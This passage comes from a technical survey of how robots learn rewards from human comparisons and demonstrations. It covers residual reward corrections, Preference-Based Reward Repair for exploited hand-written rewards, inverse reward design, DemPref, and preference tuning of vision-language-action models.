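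The distinction also weakens the argument that corrections are simple. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by return, as nearly all robot methods do. The algorithm then learns the optimal advantage, a score of 0 for the best action in each state and less for any other. This equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. If the algorithm learns it exactly, the best policy is unchanged and easy to find. Small errors can matter, though, because a robot may keep repeating a loop if the learned scores along it add up to more than zero.

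This means that the method would learn a correction even if the base reward were perfect. That correction would have to represent how promising every state is, which can be much harder to learn than a penalty for moving a table. Experiments with scripted teachers that judge by return can't reveal this problem.

One way around it is to compare whole runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this because, without randomness, return and regret agree on runs that start and end in the same states. But a label on a long run reveals little about which step was responsible. Another way is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to lead people towards the preference model that the algorithm assumes. Return remains appealing, according to the paper, because it makes learning a reward simpler.

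### How the scale of the base reward affects the correction

Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best, so engineers can normally choose any scale. But when they add a correction learned from human comparisons, the scale of the base reward determines how heavily it weighs against those comparisons.

Suppose the base reward scores one segment 5 points above another over 50 steps, the gap that gave 99.3% certainty in the earlier stochastic teacher example. If one person disagrees, the correction has to shift the difference between the totals by 5 points, or 0.1 per step, to make that answer as likely as not. If the engineer multiplies the base by ten, the gap becomes 50 points, so the model gives disagreement almost no probability and the correction has to shift the difference by 50 points. The contrary label initially produces nearly the same gradient in both cases, but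 in the second it keeps pushing the correction about ten times as far. The larger shift is useful if the label is right, but it does harm if the person made a mistake.

Dividing the original base by ten gives a gap of 0.5 and a probability of 62%, so the base has only a weak influence on the prediction. An engineer who has never thought of the formula as a prediction about people is unlikely to have picked the right scale. A sensible first step would be to use some of the comparisons to fit a single multiplier for the base, much as Knox and colleagues fitted a scale before comparing return with regret.

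The appendix to Cao and colleagues' revised paper describes a partial safeguard that divides the base reward by its standard deviation whenever the standard deviation exceeds 1. This keeps the base small enough for the correction to offset at individual steps, but a consistent gap of 1 per step still adds up to 50 over a segment, so the preferences predicted from the base can still be far too confident.

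### Limits on the size of a correction

Residual Reward Models limit the correction to between −1 and 1 per step. The correction can therefore lower one step's reward by at most 1 and raise another's by at most 1, so it can't reorder two steps whose base rewards differ by more than 2. Suppose a faulty camera classifier gives the robot a reward of 3 for a step on which it wrongly detects success, and 0 for a step it classifies correctly. The correction can at best change these rewards to 2 and 1, which leaves the false success with the higher reward.

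The limit is less strict for whole runs, because the correction can shift the difference between two 50-step runs by up to 100 points. If the false success lasts only one step, the correction can cancel its 3 points by subtracting 1 from several earlier steps, as long as those steps occur only on the way to the exploit. But if the robot can hold the pose that triggers the false success, it still collects at least 2 points per step for the rest of the run, even with the correction.

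Removing the limit would let the correction fix such errors, but it would also give mistaken labels more influence. In CoRe, Ni and colleagues reduce this trade-off by giving the base and the correction the same limits, so the correction can always offset the difference between two base rewards.

### Missing information and untried behaviour

A correction can't respond to something its network never receives. In the pushing task, the state doesn't include the table's position. A person watching the clips would see the table slide, but the network could receive almost the same numbers whether the table slid or not. It would then learn a compromise between the conflicting labels. The network might detect the slide indirectly, for example from a block that moves when nothing touches it, but the reliable solution is for an engineer to add the table's position to the inputs.

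Gaps in the base reward's information matter less if the correction network has access to what is missing. In the image experiments by Cao and colleagues, the correction network received the camera images, so it could learn from the comparisons what the heuristic base rewards lacked.

Comparisons also can't correct the reward for behaviour that the robot never tries. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this when they tested the standard correction method in the tomato world. The robot passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. The scripted teacher preferred runs that visited more of these three, so the correction raised the reward around them. This gave the robot even less reason to visit the upper half of the grid, where other tomatoes grew, and further rounds of comparisons repeated the pattern. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that Cao and colleagues avoided the problem because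 their base rewards already led the robots to make real progress.

A similar gap can exist between simulation and reality. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons don't determine the reward of any step that can't occur in the environment where people collect them. If a simulated table can't tip over, the correction the network gives for a tipping table is an untested extrapolation.

If the network overestimates the reward of untried behaviour, the robot will probably try it, and the next comparisons can correct the mistake. If the network underestimates the reward, the robot avoids the behaviour, and further comparisons can correct the mistake only if that behaviour comes from another source, such as a reference policy.

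## Repairing a hand-written reward that gets exploited

Preference-Based Reward Repair, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed for exploited rewards, starts using a reference policy in the first round. The reference policy is a controller the owner already has, perhaps one built from rules of thumb or trained to copy a few demonstrations, and it doesn't have to be good.

In each round, the program first trains a policy on the current reward. It then records several runs of that policy and several of the reference policy, and a labeller compares every run from one with every run from the other. A correction network, restarted from random weights, learns from all the comparisons collected so far. The base reward plus this correction becomes the reward for the next round. For the pushing arm, the first round might compare runs that move the table with runs of an older, clumsier controller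 that doesn't move it.

### Raising the good run or lowering the bad one

Suppose the base reward gives 4 to a run that moves the table and 3 to a clumsy push, and the labeller prefers the clumsy push. As in the earlier table-moving example, shifting the difference by 3 points in the push's favour raises the probability of that choice from 27% to 88%. The correction can raise the clumsy push from 3 to 6, lower the table-moving run from 4 to 1, or split the 3 points between them. The cross-entropy loss is the same in every case, so the label alone doesn't determine which correction to make.

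The choice affects what the robot tries next. A clean push that neither policy has made yet might score 3.5 under the base reward. If the correction raises the clumsy push to 6, the robot will copy it. If the correction lowers the table-moving run to 1 and changes nothing else, the clean push has the highest score and the robot will try it.

Preference-Based Reward Repair favours lowering by adding two penalties to the usual loss:

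$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the correction summed over a run $\tau$. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the base reward ranks as the labeller did, and $D^-$ contains the rest. The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the base reward plus the correction. The second penalizes any correction to pairs the base ranks correctly. The third applies to pairs the base ranks wrongly, and penalizes changes to the preferred run only. In the example, with a weight of 1, raising the clumsy push's reward by 3 incurs a penalty of 9, while lowering the table-moving run's reward by 3 incurs none.

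In the experiments, both weights are 10 divided by the number of pairs in $D^+$. They shrink as $D^+$ grows, so enough evidence can still raise a reward. As written, the penalties apply only to the total correction over a run, so positive and negative corrections within it can cancel.

Lowering is the better choice if the base reward is optimistic, meaning that it never gives a step less than the ground-truth reward would. Every correction it needs is then negative or zero. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most published cases of reward hacking are of this kind, because designers misjudge how small rewards add up or fail to foresee an exploit. A reward that lacks a penalty for moving the table is one example. However, adding a large enough constant to every step makes any reward optimistic without changing how it ranks runs of equal length. In practice, the choice therefore depends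 on whether the base reward underrates good behaviour relative to the alternatives.

If it does, the method can stop too early. Suppose the best run is a gentle push that the base reward scores at only 2. After the first repair, the robot makes the clean push, and the labeller prefers it to the clumsy one. The base reward already ranks the two pushes that way, so the loss discourages further correction and the robot never tries the gentle push. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small example that ends this way, with a policy better than the reference but not the best available. In another example, which suits the method, a single comparison leads to the best of $n$ actions, while comparing random pairs takes $n/2$ comparisons on average.

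### Four simulated tasks

None of the four test tasks involves a physical robot, and only the gridworld is a toy problem.

| Task | Base reward and how the learner exploits it | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed, so automated cars block a motorway's on-ramp | Copied from a few runs of a formula that imitates human drivers | 361 |
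| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns, so restrictions stay high when infections are low | Copied from real governments' strategies | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Rewards low treatment costs, so the patient's health suffers | Copied from a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Tomato gridworld | Rewards standing on the sprinkler, so the robot stays there | Trained to water only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

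A stochastic scripted teacher made every comparison, so some labels were wrong. It compared whole runs, except in the insulin task, where the researchers cut each 5,760-step run into thirds because of memory limits. At ten seconds a comparison, one round would take a person about an hour on the traffic task and seventeen hours on the pandemic task. Many of these labels are redundant. The 361 comparisons in a traffic round come from only 38 runs, which a perfectly consistent person could rank with about 150.

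The baselines include learning the reward from scratch, Residual Reward Models, and versions of both that penalise the policy for straying from the reference. Another baseline trains on the base reward with the same penalty but without comparisons. Its designers tuned the penalty using the ground-truth reward, so its results are roughly the best that such a constraint can achieve. A policy trained directly on the ground-truth reward provides an upper limit.

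The main results average three random seeds and appear only as plots. After two rounds, Preference-Based Reward Repair scored well above every baseline on three tasks and matched learning from scratch on traffic control. Two rounds required 722 comparisons in the gridworld and 12,482 on the pandemic task, where labelling would take about 35 hours. By the end, it had matched or outperformed every baseline on every task, and it always outperformed its reference policy.

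In a November 2026 revision, the researchers added six seeds and averaged the middle five of the nine results. On every task except traffic control, their method was significantly better than each baseline in at least one round. This standard is lenient because there were several rounds to choose from, but the method's average was never below any baseline's from the second round onwards.

The result for Residual Reward Models should be read with some caution. To treat all methods alike, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained the policies with PPO, but Cao and colleagues' own method had left the puck task mostly unsolved when they used that algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also kept the method's limit of 1 on each step's correction, regardless of the scale of the task's rewards. They treated the scratch baseline more fairly. It could use runs from the reference policy, and adding PEBBLE's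 opening exploration didn't close its early gap on the other three tasks.

All the methods benefited from information a real user wouldn't have, because the researchers chose the networks' size and learning rate using labelled runs, some of them from a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. More importantly, no engineer tried to fix the base rewards by hand. Someone who saw the robot standing on the sprinkler might have deleted the reward for that square. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conjecture that manual editing is slow and needs expertise many users lack, but they did not test this.

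### The loss and the choice of comparisons

Preference-Based Reward Repair differs from Residual Reward Models both in its loss and in which runs it compares. To test the effect of the loss alone, the researchers kept the comparisons with the reference policy but used the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Performance fell and became less stable on all four tasks. In the gridworld, the reference policy waters three tomatoes, and early on the labeller usually preferred its runs. The ordinary loss raised the reward along the reference policy's path, so the robot went there and ignored the tomatoes on the other side of the grid.

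They then used the new loss in Residual Reward Models, with and without the penalty for straying from the reference. These versions needed more comparisons than the full method on every task except traffic control, so both parts contribute. Replacing half of the comparisons against the reference with comparisons between the current policy's own runs also hurt early performance in the gridworld and the pandemic task, although it eventually helped in the pandemic task.

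The effect of removing one penalty at a time varied by task. On traffic control and in the gridworld, either penalty alone was enough. Dropping the penalty on pairs the base reward ranks correctly did the most harm on the pandemic task, while dropping the one that favours lowering the reward did the most harm on insulin dosing. The insulin result is surprising because that is the one original task where the base reward isn't optimistic. It penalises good treatment because good treatment costs money. The penalty that favours lowering seems to help for a reason other than the one that motivated it, perhaps by keeping the correction small.

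### Tests with worse inputs

To test the optimism assumption further, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote new base rewards for the other three tasks. In the gridworld, a base reward that penalised three of the nine tomatoes slowed learning, but the robot eventually scored close to the best possible. In traffic control, a base reward that gave no credit for speed needed only one round of repair. For the pandemic task, they made the penalty for critical cases twenty times smaller. A smaller penalty can only raise the score, so this base reward still meets their definition of optimism and doesn't test what happens when the assumption fails.

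When the base reward came from a random neural network, the repair failed, and the gridworld robot never came close to the best score. The researchers recommend learning from scratch when no informative formula exists. Cao and colleagues succeeded with random base rewards, but on different tasks and with a perfect teacher.

A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the usual ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that a reference needs to visit different situations from the trained policy, but doesn't have to perform well. That may not hold for a robot arm. An owner might well prefer a run that moves the table to one of random flailing, since the block at least reaches its target. The run that moves the table also scores higher under the base reward, so the loss would preserve the behaviour that needs correcting.

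The researchers also made the simulated labeller less reliable in the gridworld by halving the effect of every difference in reward. If the labeller had judged a pair correctly 90% of the time, it now did so 75% of the time, and the robot's performance fell. Reducing the effect by only 10% did not change performance. The researchers did not test labels reversed regardless of how obvious the answer was, the kind of mistake that did the most damage in the first version of Cao and colleagues' paper.

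A repaired reward should also work for policies trained later. New policies trained with different random seeds did nearly as well as possible on the three larger tasks. But on insulin dosing, performance eventually deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The repair had fixed the exploits that policies found in the original number of training steps, and policies trained for longer apparently found others. The researchers advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, which limits how far an owner can later improve the robot.

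### What the proofs cover

One theorem bounds cumulative regret, defined here as the total value lost over $T$ rounds by running the two compared policies instead of the best one. The bound grows as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound on average loss per round. The proof assumes that a run's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

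It also applies to a different version of the algorithm, which keeps track of every policy that could still be the best. If comparing the current policy with the reference would reveal too little, that version compares the pair of candidates it is least certain about. This calculation is intractable with neural networks, so the algorithm always uses the reference in the main experiments. The revised paper tests the policy-tracking version in three random worlds with six states each, where losses grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Even there, the researchers had to shrink the theorem's margin of uncertainty, because the algorithm would never have ruled out any policy with the full margin.

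The limit matches, up to a constant, the known limit for learning the whole reward from comparisons. It therefore gives no theoretical reason to think that starting from a base reward reduces the number of comparisons needed; the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

Another theorem does cover the version without explicit exploration. It guarantees that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The guarantee requires error-free labels that reflect regret as Knox and colleagues use the term, meaning how far a run falls short of the best possible behaviour. The labeller must also compare every possible pair of runs from the two policies, and the repaired reward must agree with every label.

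A policy that is optimal under the repaired reward has zero regret under it in every run, so none of its runs ranks below a run of the reference under that reward. If the policy hasn't changed since the last round, the labeller has already compared these runs, and the repaired reward matches the labels. The policy's runs must then be at least as good as the reference's by the labeller's standard too. This could fail if the labels were based on total reward, because a good policy can have an unlucky run.

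The experiments don't meet these conditions because they used noisy labels based on total reward. The guarantee is also only as strong as the reference policy, so it is very weak if the reference is a random controller.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Reward repair produces a single corrected reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead keep a range of rewards that the designer might have meant. Their method assumes that the designer chose a formula because it produced good behaviour in the training environment. If $\tilde w$ are the weights the designer wrote and $w^*$ the weights that express what the designer wants, the probability of writing $\tilde w$ is

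$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature totals, such as metres travelled on grass, of a robot trained on $\tilde w$. The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is how good that behaviour really is, and $\beta$ expresses how reliably the designer picks a good formula. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible intention:

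$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

$Z(w^*)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the formulas the designer could have written. It prevents a candidate from gaining probability just because it scores all behaviour highly.

In the paper's test, a simulated robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map has no lava, so the lava total in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever the designer writes. Lava weights of 0 and −10 therefore explain the designer's choice equally well, and both stay in the range. When lava appears on a new map, the robot plans for the worst reward among sampled candidates and goes around the lava. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the formula literally, even when the designer had no feature for lava and the robot worked from 50 raw measurements per square.

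This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and note that their method relies on weighted sums of features and that they did not test it with people.

The two methods suit different faults. If an engineer tuned the pushing reward with the table bolted down, inverse reward design would leave the weight on table movement uncertain and make the arm careful around a loose table. But if the table was already sliding during training and the engineer never noticed, inverse reward design would treat the sliding as evidence of what the engineer wanted. Reward repair can correct that exploit because a person reviews the behaviour, but it doesn't make the arm similarly careful in situations that no run has reached.

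### Asking about candidate rewards

A finished reward formula shows only which behaviour the designer thought best. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) therefore ask the designer a series of questions about worse options. In their example, the owner of a flight-booking program forgot to penalise overnight flights because the program had never wrongly picked one. The method offers the owner two deliberately incomplete rewards, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Choosing the second shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to the owner, even though neither flight is the best available.

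With two options, the model of the designer's choice is the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the expected true value of the behaviour that each reward produces. The designer can also answer by adjusting a few weights while the program holds the others fixed. To choose a question, the program maximises the expected information gain:

$$H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[H[\text{answer} \mid r^*]\big]$$

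$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $r^*$ is the ground-truth reward. The best question is one that the designer would answer consistently but whose answer the program can't predict. If the program assigns equal probability to both answers, the first term is 1 bit. If a designer with any particular goal would give the same answer 90% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits, and the question provides about 0.53 bits of information on average.

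Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choosing flights and on a small navigation task, each with 20 features, and asked 20 questions per experiment. Well-chosen questions led to better decisions in new environments than random questions or ordinary inverse reward design. However, the designer was a program, and the inference used that program's exact error rate. The true reward was also always among the candidates, which nobody can ensure with a human designer.

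Preference-Based Reward Repair needs a rough formula, a second controller and hundreds or thousands of judgements, but the people making the judgements don't need to understand the formula. Inverse reward design needs no further human input once the formula is written, but the formula has to work in a known training environment, and someone has to define features that can express the real goal. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate formula for each training environment, which is easier, and then infers a common goal from all of them.

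The active version asks a designer to make perhaps 20 careful choices, which they can do by watching the behaviour each candidate reward produces. Mindermann and colleagues computed the behaviour for a pool of 100 candidates in advance so that they could offer those choices without delay. For a robot arm, that would mean training up to 100 policies before the first question. The questions also can't reveal the weight of a feature missing from the training environment, so if the table is bolted down there, no answer would show how much the owner minds it moving.

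## Refining a reward inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reward design treats a written formula as evidence of what its designer wants. Inverse reinforcement learning treats demonstrations the same way. It takes recordings of someone doing a task and infers a reward under which those movements would have been good choices. A robot can then train on this reward in situations that nobody demonstrated. The inferred reward is usually vague, but human comparisons can make it more precise.

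### What demonstrations leave open

In the earlier example, the careful operator's slow, straight push fits a reward for slowness, a reward for straight paths, or one that only measures whether the block arrives. Demonstrations in more varied settings could distinguish these rewards. However, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that people find it hard to come up with an informative set of settings, and that building several physical ones may be impractical.

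Demonstrations on a robot are poor records of what the operator intended. People often steer an arm through an interface with fewer controls than the arm has joints, so the recording includes their mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that the features used to describe them inevitably miss something the expert cared about. Even skilled demonstrations can mislead. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they did.

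Demonstrations also reveal little about behaviour that nobody tried. If the operator never bumped the table, the recordings barely show how much a bump would have mattered. Comparisons can cover such cases because people can judge movements they could never have steered the robot through. But learning the whole reward from comparisons would take many answers.

### Starting with demonstrations and adding comparisons

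Palan and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons in a method called DemPref, which Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) extended in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum $w\cdot\Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists features that the researchers define in advance, such as the gripper's average distance from its goal, and $w$ contains the unknown weights. DemPref maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over all possible $w$, rather than a single estimate.

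Demonstrations $\xi^D_1,\dots,\xi^D_L$ set the initial belief:

$$b_0(w)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\beta_D\,w\cdot\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Phi(\xi^D_j)\Big)\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the belief before any demonstration and is the same for all weights. $\beta_D$ sets how far to trust the demonstrator. It was 0.02 in most of the extension's experiments, so each demonstration changed the belief only slightly. Unlike the formula in inverse reward design, this one has no normalising term, so weights that give every run a high score can gain probability from a demonstration.

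The robot then shows the person a pair of trajectories $Q_i$, and the answer $q_i$ updates the belief:

$$b_{i+1}(w)\;\propto\;P(q_i\mid Q_i,w)\;b_i(w)$$

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of the person's answer. Suppose the pushing arm's reward has only three possible weightings. The slow demonstrations favour the one that rewards slowness, but when shown a slow push and a fast push, the person chooses the fast one.

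| Candidate weighting | Belief after demonstrations | Probability of choosing the fast push | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values slow movement | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Values early arrival | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Values a straight path | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The products add up to 0.43, and dividing each by this sum gives the new beliefs. After a single answer, early arrival is the most probable explanation, but the demonstrations still affect the beliefs. Without them, all three candidates would have started equal, and the beliefs after the same answer would have been 0.13, 0.47 and 0.40.

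### Choosing which trajectories to compare

The original DemPref chooses each pair by a rule called volume removal:

$$\max_{\xi_1,\xi_2}\;\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(\xi_1\mid w)],\;\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(\xi_2\mid w)]\big\}$$

The expectations average over the current belief. Each term is the share of belief that one answer would remove before the probabilities are rescaled. The rule picks the question whose smaller share is largest. In the example, choosing the fast push removes 0.57 of the belief and choosing the slow push removes 0.43, so the question's score is 0.43.

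Bıyık and colleagues found a flaw in volume removal. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, the Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a probability of one half, whatever the weights. The question scores 0.5, the highest possible score, although the answer provides no information. Volume removal also tends to select pairs of slightly different trajectories that people can hardly tell apart.

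The extension replaces the rule with expected information gain, the criterion that Mindermann and colleagues used for questions about candidate rewards. A question's score is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty. A choice between two identical trajectories scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The choice between slow and fast scores 0.99 − 0.82 = 0.17 bits, because a person with any of the three goals would often give the less expected answer.

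The designer can also subtract a penalty from the information each question is expected to provide, for example to account for the time it takes to answer. The robot stops asking when no remaining question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. If the penalty were 0.2 bits per question and the slow and fast pushes were the best available pair, the robot would stop without asking about them.

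### Simulated users

Palan and colleagues first tested DemPref with a program in place of the person. They hand-tuned the weights of the program's true reward. An optimiser produced demonstrations for that reward, and the program answered 25 questions with the errors that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The tasks were driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a simulated seven-joint Fetch arm.

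Learning from one demonstration and 10 questions brought the weights as close to their true values as learning from questions alone did with 30 questions in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching. Both approaches used the same rule to select questions, so the demonstration explains why fewer were needed.

More demonstrations didn't always help. Three worked better than one in the landing task and, early on, in the driving task. In the reaching task, three did worse than one but still better than none. The researchers attribute the reaching result to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations for the arm, since several poor ones make the robot more confident in the wrong weights. The missing normalising term may also contribute, because each further demonstration multiplies the belief by another factor computed without it.

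In a variant called Iterated Correction, the person ranks the demonstration against newly generated trajectories, and the winner takes the demonstration's place in the next question. This guarantees at least one sensible option in each question, which helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the landing task, 10 of these questions achieved as much as about 20 questions without the variant when the demonstration was poor, and about 15 when it was good.

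### People teaching a Fetch arm

Fifteen participants then taught a physical Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping the gripper low. They steered the arm with a keyboard. Each participant trained the robot twice, once with standard inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations and once with DemPref from one demonstration and 15 answers. The researchers trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward, ran it on the real arm in a slightly different setting, and asked the participants to judge the results.

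Participants judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred to use DemPref in future (p = 0.02 for both). The robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the goal. Its reward gave so much weight to avoiding the block that, when the block stood closer to the arm than in training, approaching the goal lowered the total reward.

Palan and colleagues chose the numbers of demonstrations and questions so that a simulated user would teach the robot about equally well either way. The difference with real participants therefore suggests that the participants gave worse demonstrations than the simulated user did. Several said they had struggled to control the arm.

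However, participants didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and one participant found the questions hard to understand.

Bıyık and colleagues later compared two rules for choosing questions, volume removal and information gain. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and tossing an object into baskets, and twelve answered questions about the physical Fetch arm. For each task, each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from their answers to those questions.

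These studies show that people's comparisons can repair a reward inferred from their demonstrations, but they provide little evidence that comparisons outperform an engineered reward. In the reaching task, the researchers had already defined three features, so only three weights remained to be found. Training took each participant about half an hour, and an engineer might have tried several settings by hand in that time. In the later study, participants ranked the features by importance before answering any questions, and an engineer could have used that ranking to choose the weights. No group answered questions without giving a demonstration, so the demonstration's benefit was measured only with simulated users.

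### Why demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations before comparisons gives the robot at least as much information, on average, as the reverse order. They argue that a demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing it. If the demonstrations already show that the gripper should stay low, the robot can ask about speed instead.

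The proof assumes that demonstrations follow the noisy model behind the first update formula, and that answering questions doesn't change how people demonstrate. The second assumption may not hold in practice, because someone who has watched the arm repeatedly swing near the block might realise what it hasn't learned and demonstrate that.

The proof also has a gap when the robot asks several questions. With one question, the robot picks the most informative one given the demonstration, so no other choice can do better. With several, it picks each question without planning ahead, and the best next question doesn't always belong to the best series. The proof requires a guarantee that, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere, this way of choosing questions doesn't have in general.

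In simulations with one perfect demonstration and 15 questions, using the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better than using it later. Leaving it out did much more harm than delaying it, especially when there were few questions.

### Later work on choosing comparisons

DemPref models the reward as a weighted sum of a short list of features, so it depends on those features being suitable. In recent research, robots still ask about whatever remains uncertain, but researchers have changed what people compare or how the robot represents its uncertainty.

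*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) stays closest to the original. The robot's initial belief is narrow for weights it already knows well and flat for the others, so information gain automatically selects trajectories that differ in the uncertain features. For each question, the model uses a separate number per feature to describe how strongly that feature influences the person's answer, rather than assuming that people weigh every feature equally carefully. The robot can also direct the person's attention to the features it needs to learn about.

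*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies active questioning to neural-network rewards. Maintaining a belief over all of a network's parameters would take too much computation, so the method works in a much smaller subspace. The experiments cover 12 simulated tasks and include labels from crowd workers, but for real robot recordings the researchers generated the labels automatically by preferring a successful run to a failed one. These labels can train a reward to distinguish success from failure, but they contain no judgement about how the robot should do the task.

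Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, address the complaint that the criterion for a comparison is unclear. People watch two complete runs, name the qualities they want to compare, such as speed, carefulness or object placement, and choose a winner for each. A reward network receives each quality as text and learns a separate score for it through the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers train a policy to produce behaviour with specified scores, then request high scores.

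Across four real and two simulated tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, this method outperformed training on success alone or on ordinary comparisons by 38 percentage points. An engineered reward for each quality might have narrowed the gap, but such rewards would be hard to write from camera images. Unlike DemPref, the method doesn't need a list of features before the first question, because people can name new qualities as they watch the robot.

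### Fine-tuning a neural reward

Researchers have also applied DemPref's sequence to neural rewards by training a network on demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on comparisons. Unlike DemPref, which keeps the demonstrations in its belief about the reward after every answer, fine-tuning uses a loss that contains only comparisons, so nothing directly prevents the network from losing what it learned from the demonstrations.

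*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) says that learning a reward from demonstrations and then refining it with human comparisons works well in practice, but that information found only in the demonstrations may be forgotten or never used. This is more likely if the policy explores too little while training on the demonstration reward, because the people comparing its behaviour never see what that reward would have encouraged.

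Cao and colleagues inferred a reward from 50 demonstrations of pressing a button, then fine-tuned it on comparisons from a scripted teacher. The success rate stalled at 20%, but it reached 100% when they instead kept the inferred reward fixed and trained a separate correction.

To find out why, they measured the norm of the gradient, which shows how strongly the loss is changing the network. When they switched from the demonstration loss to the comparison loss at 400,000 steps, the norm fell almost to zero and the reward network stopped learning. They argue that the switch is unstable because the two losses produce gradients of different sizes and directions. A separate correction avoids this problem because it trains on only one loss.

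The measurement shows that learning stopped, but not exactly why. A change in direction wouldn't by itself make a gradient disappear. The first stage may have pushed parts of the network into a range where their outputs hardly respond to further changes, while a new correction network would start outside that range. If so, rescaling the outputs, replacing the last layer or continuing to train on some demonstrations might fix the problem. Cao and colleagues don't report testing these fixes, and they measured the gradient on only one task. Their result is good evidence against simply switching losses, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning always fails.

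Inverse reinforcement learning of this kind trains a policy alongside the reward, and the researchers report in their appendix that they kept a reward from a point when evaluation success had reached 100%. A user would therefore already have had a working button-pressing policy before the first comparison. The experiment tests whether a new policy can learn from the inferred reward and the comparisons, which matters when the old policy no longer suits the robot or the task.

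### Using a demonstration-trained policy as the base reward

Many recent robots run vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn mostly by imitating demonstrations, so they have no inferred reward to correct. Preference tuning can still correct the models by treating the imitation policy as a base reward.

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)$ be the probability that the demonstration-trained policy takes action $a$ after observation $o$. Preference tuning looks for a new policy $\pi$ that scores well on a learned reward $g$ without straying too far from the old one:

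$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[g(o,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the new policy's actions. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\underbrace{\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)}_{\text{base reward}}+\underbrace{g(o,a)}_{\text{correction}}\big]+\beta H(\pi)$$

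The policy therefore trains on a base reward plus a correction. The base is high for actions that the demonstrators would probably have taken, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ adds a bonus for keeping the actions varied. The best policy has the form

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\frac{1}{Z(o)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\,e^{g(o,a)/\beta}$$

where $Z(o)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the demonstration policy pushes slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.2, and comparisons teach a correction 2 points higher for the fast push. With $\beta=1$, the fast push becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the slow one. With $\beta=2$, the slow push stays slightly more likely, so $\beta$ determines how much evidence it takes to override the demonstrations.

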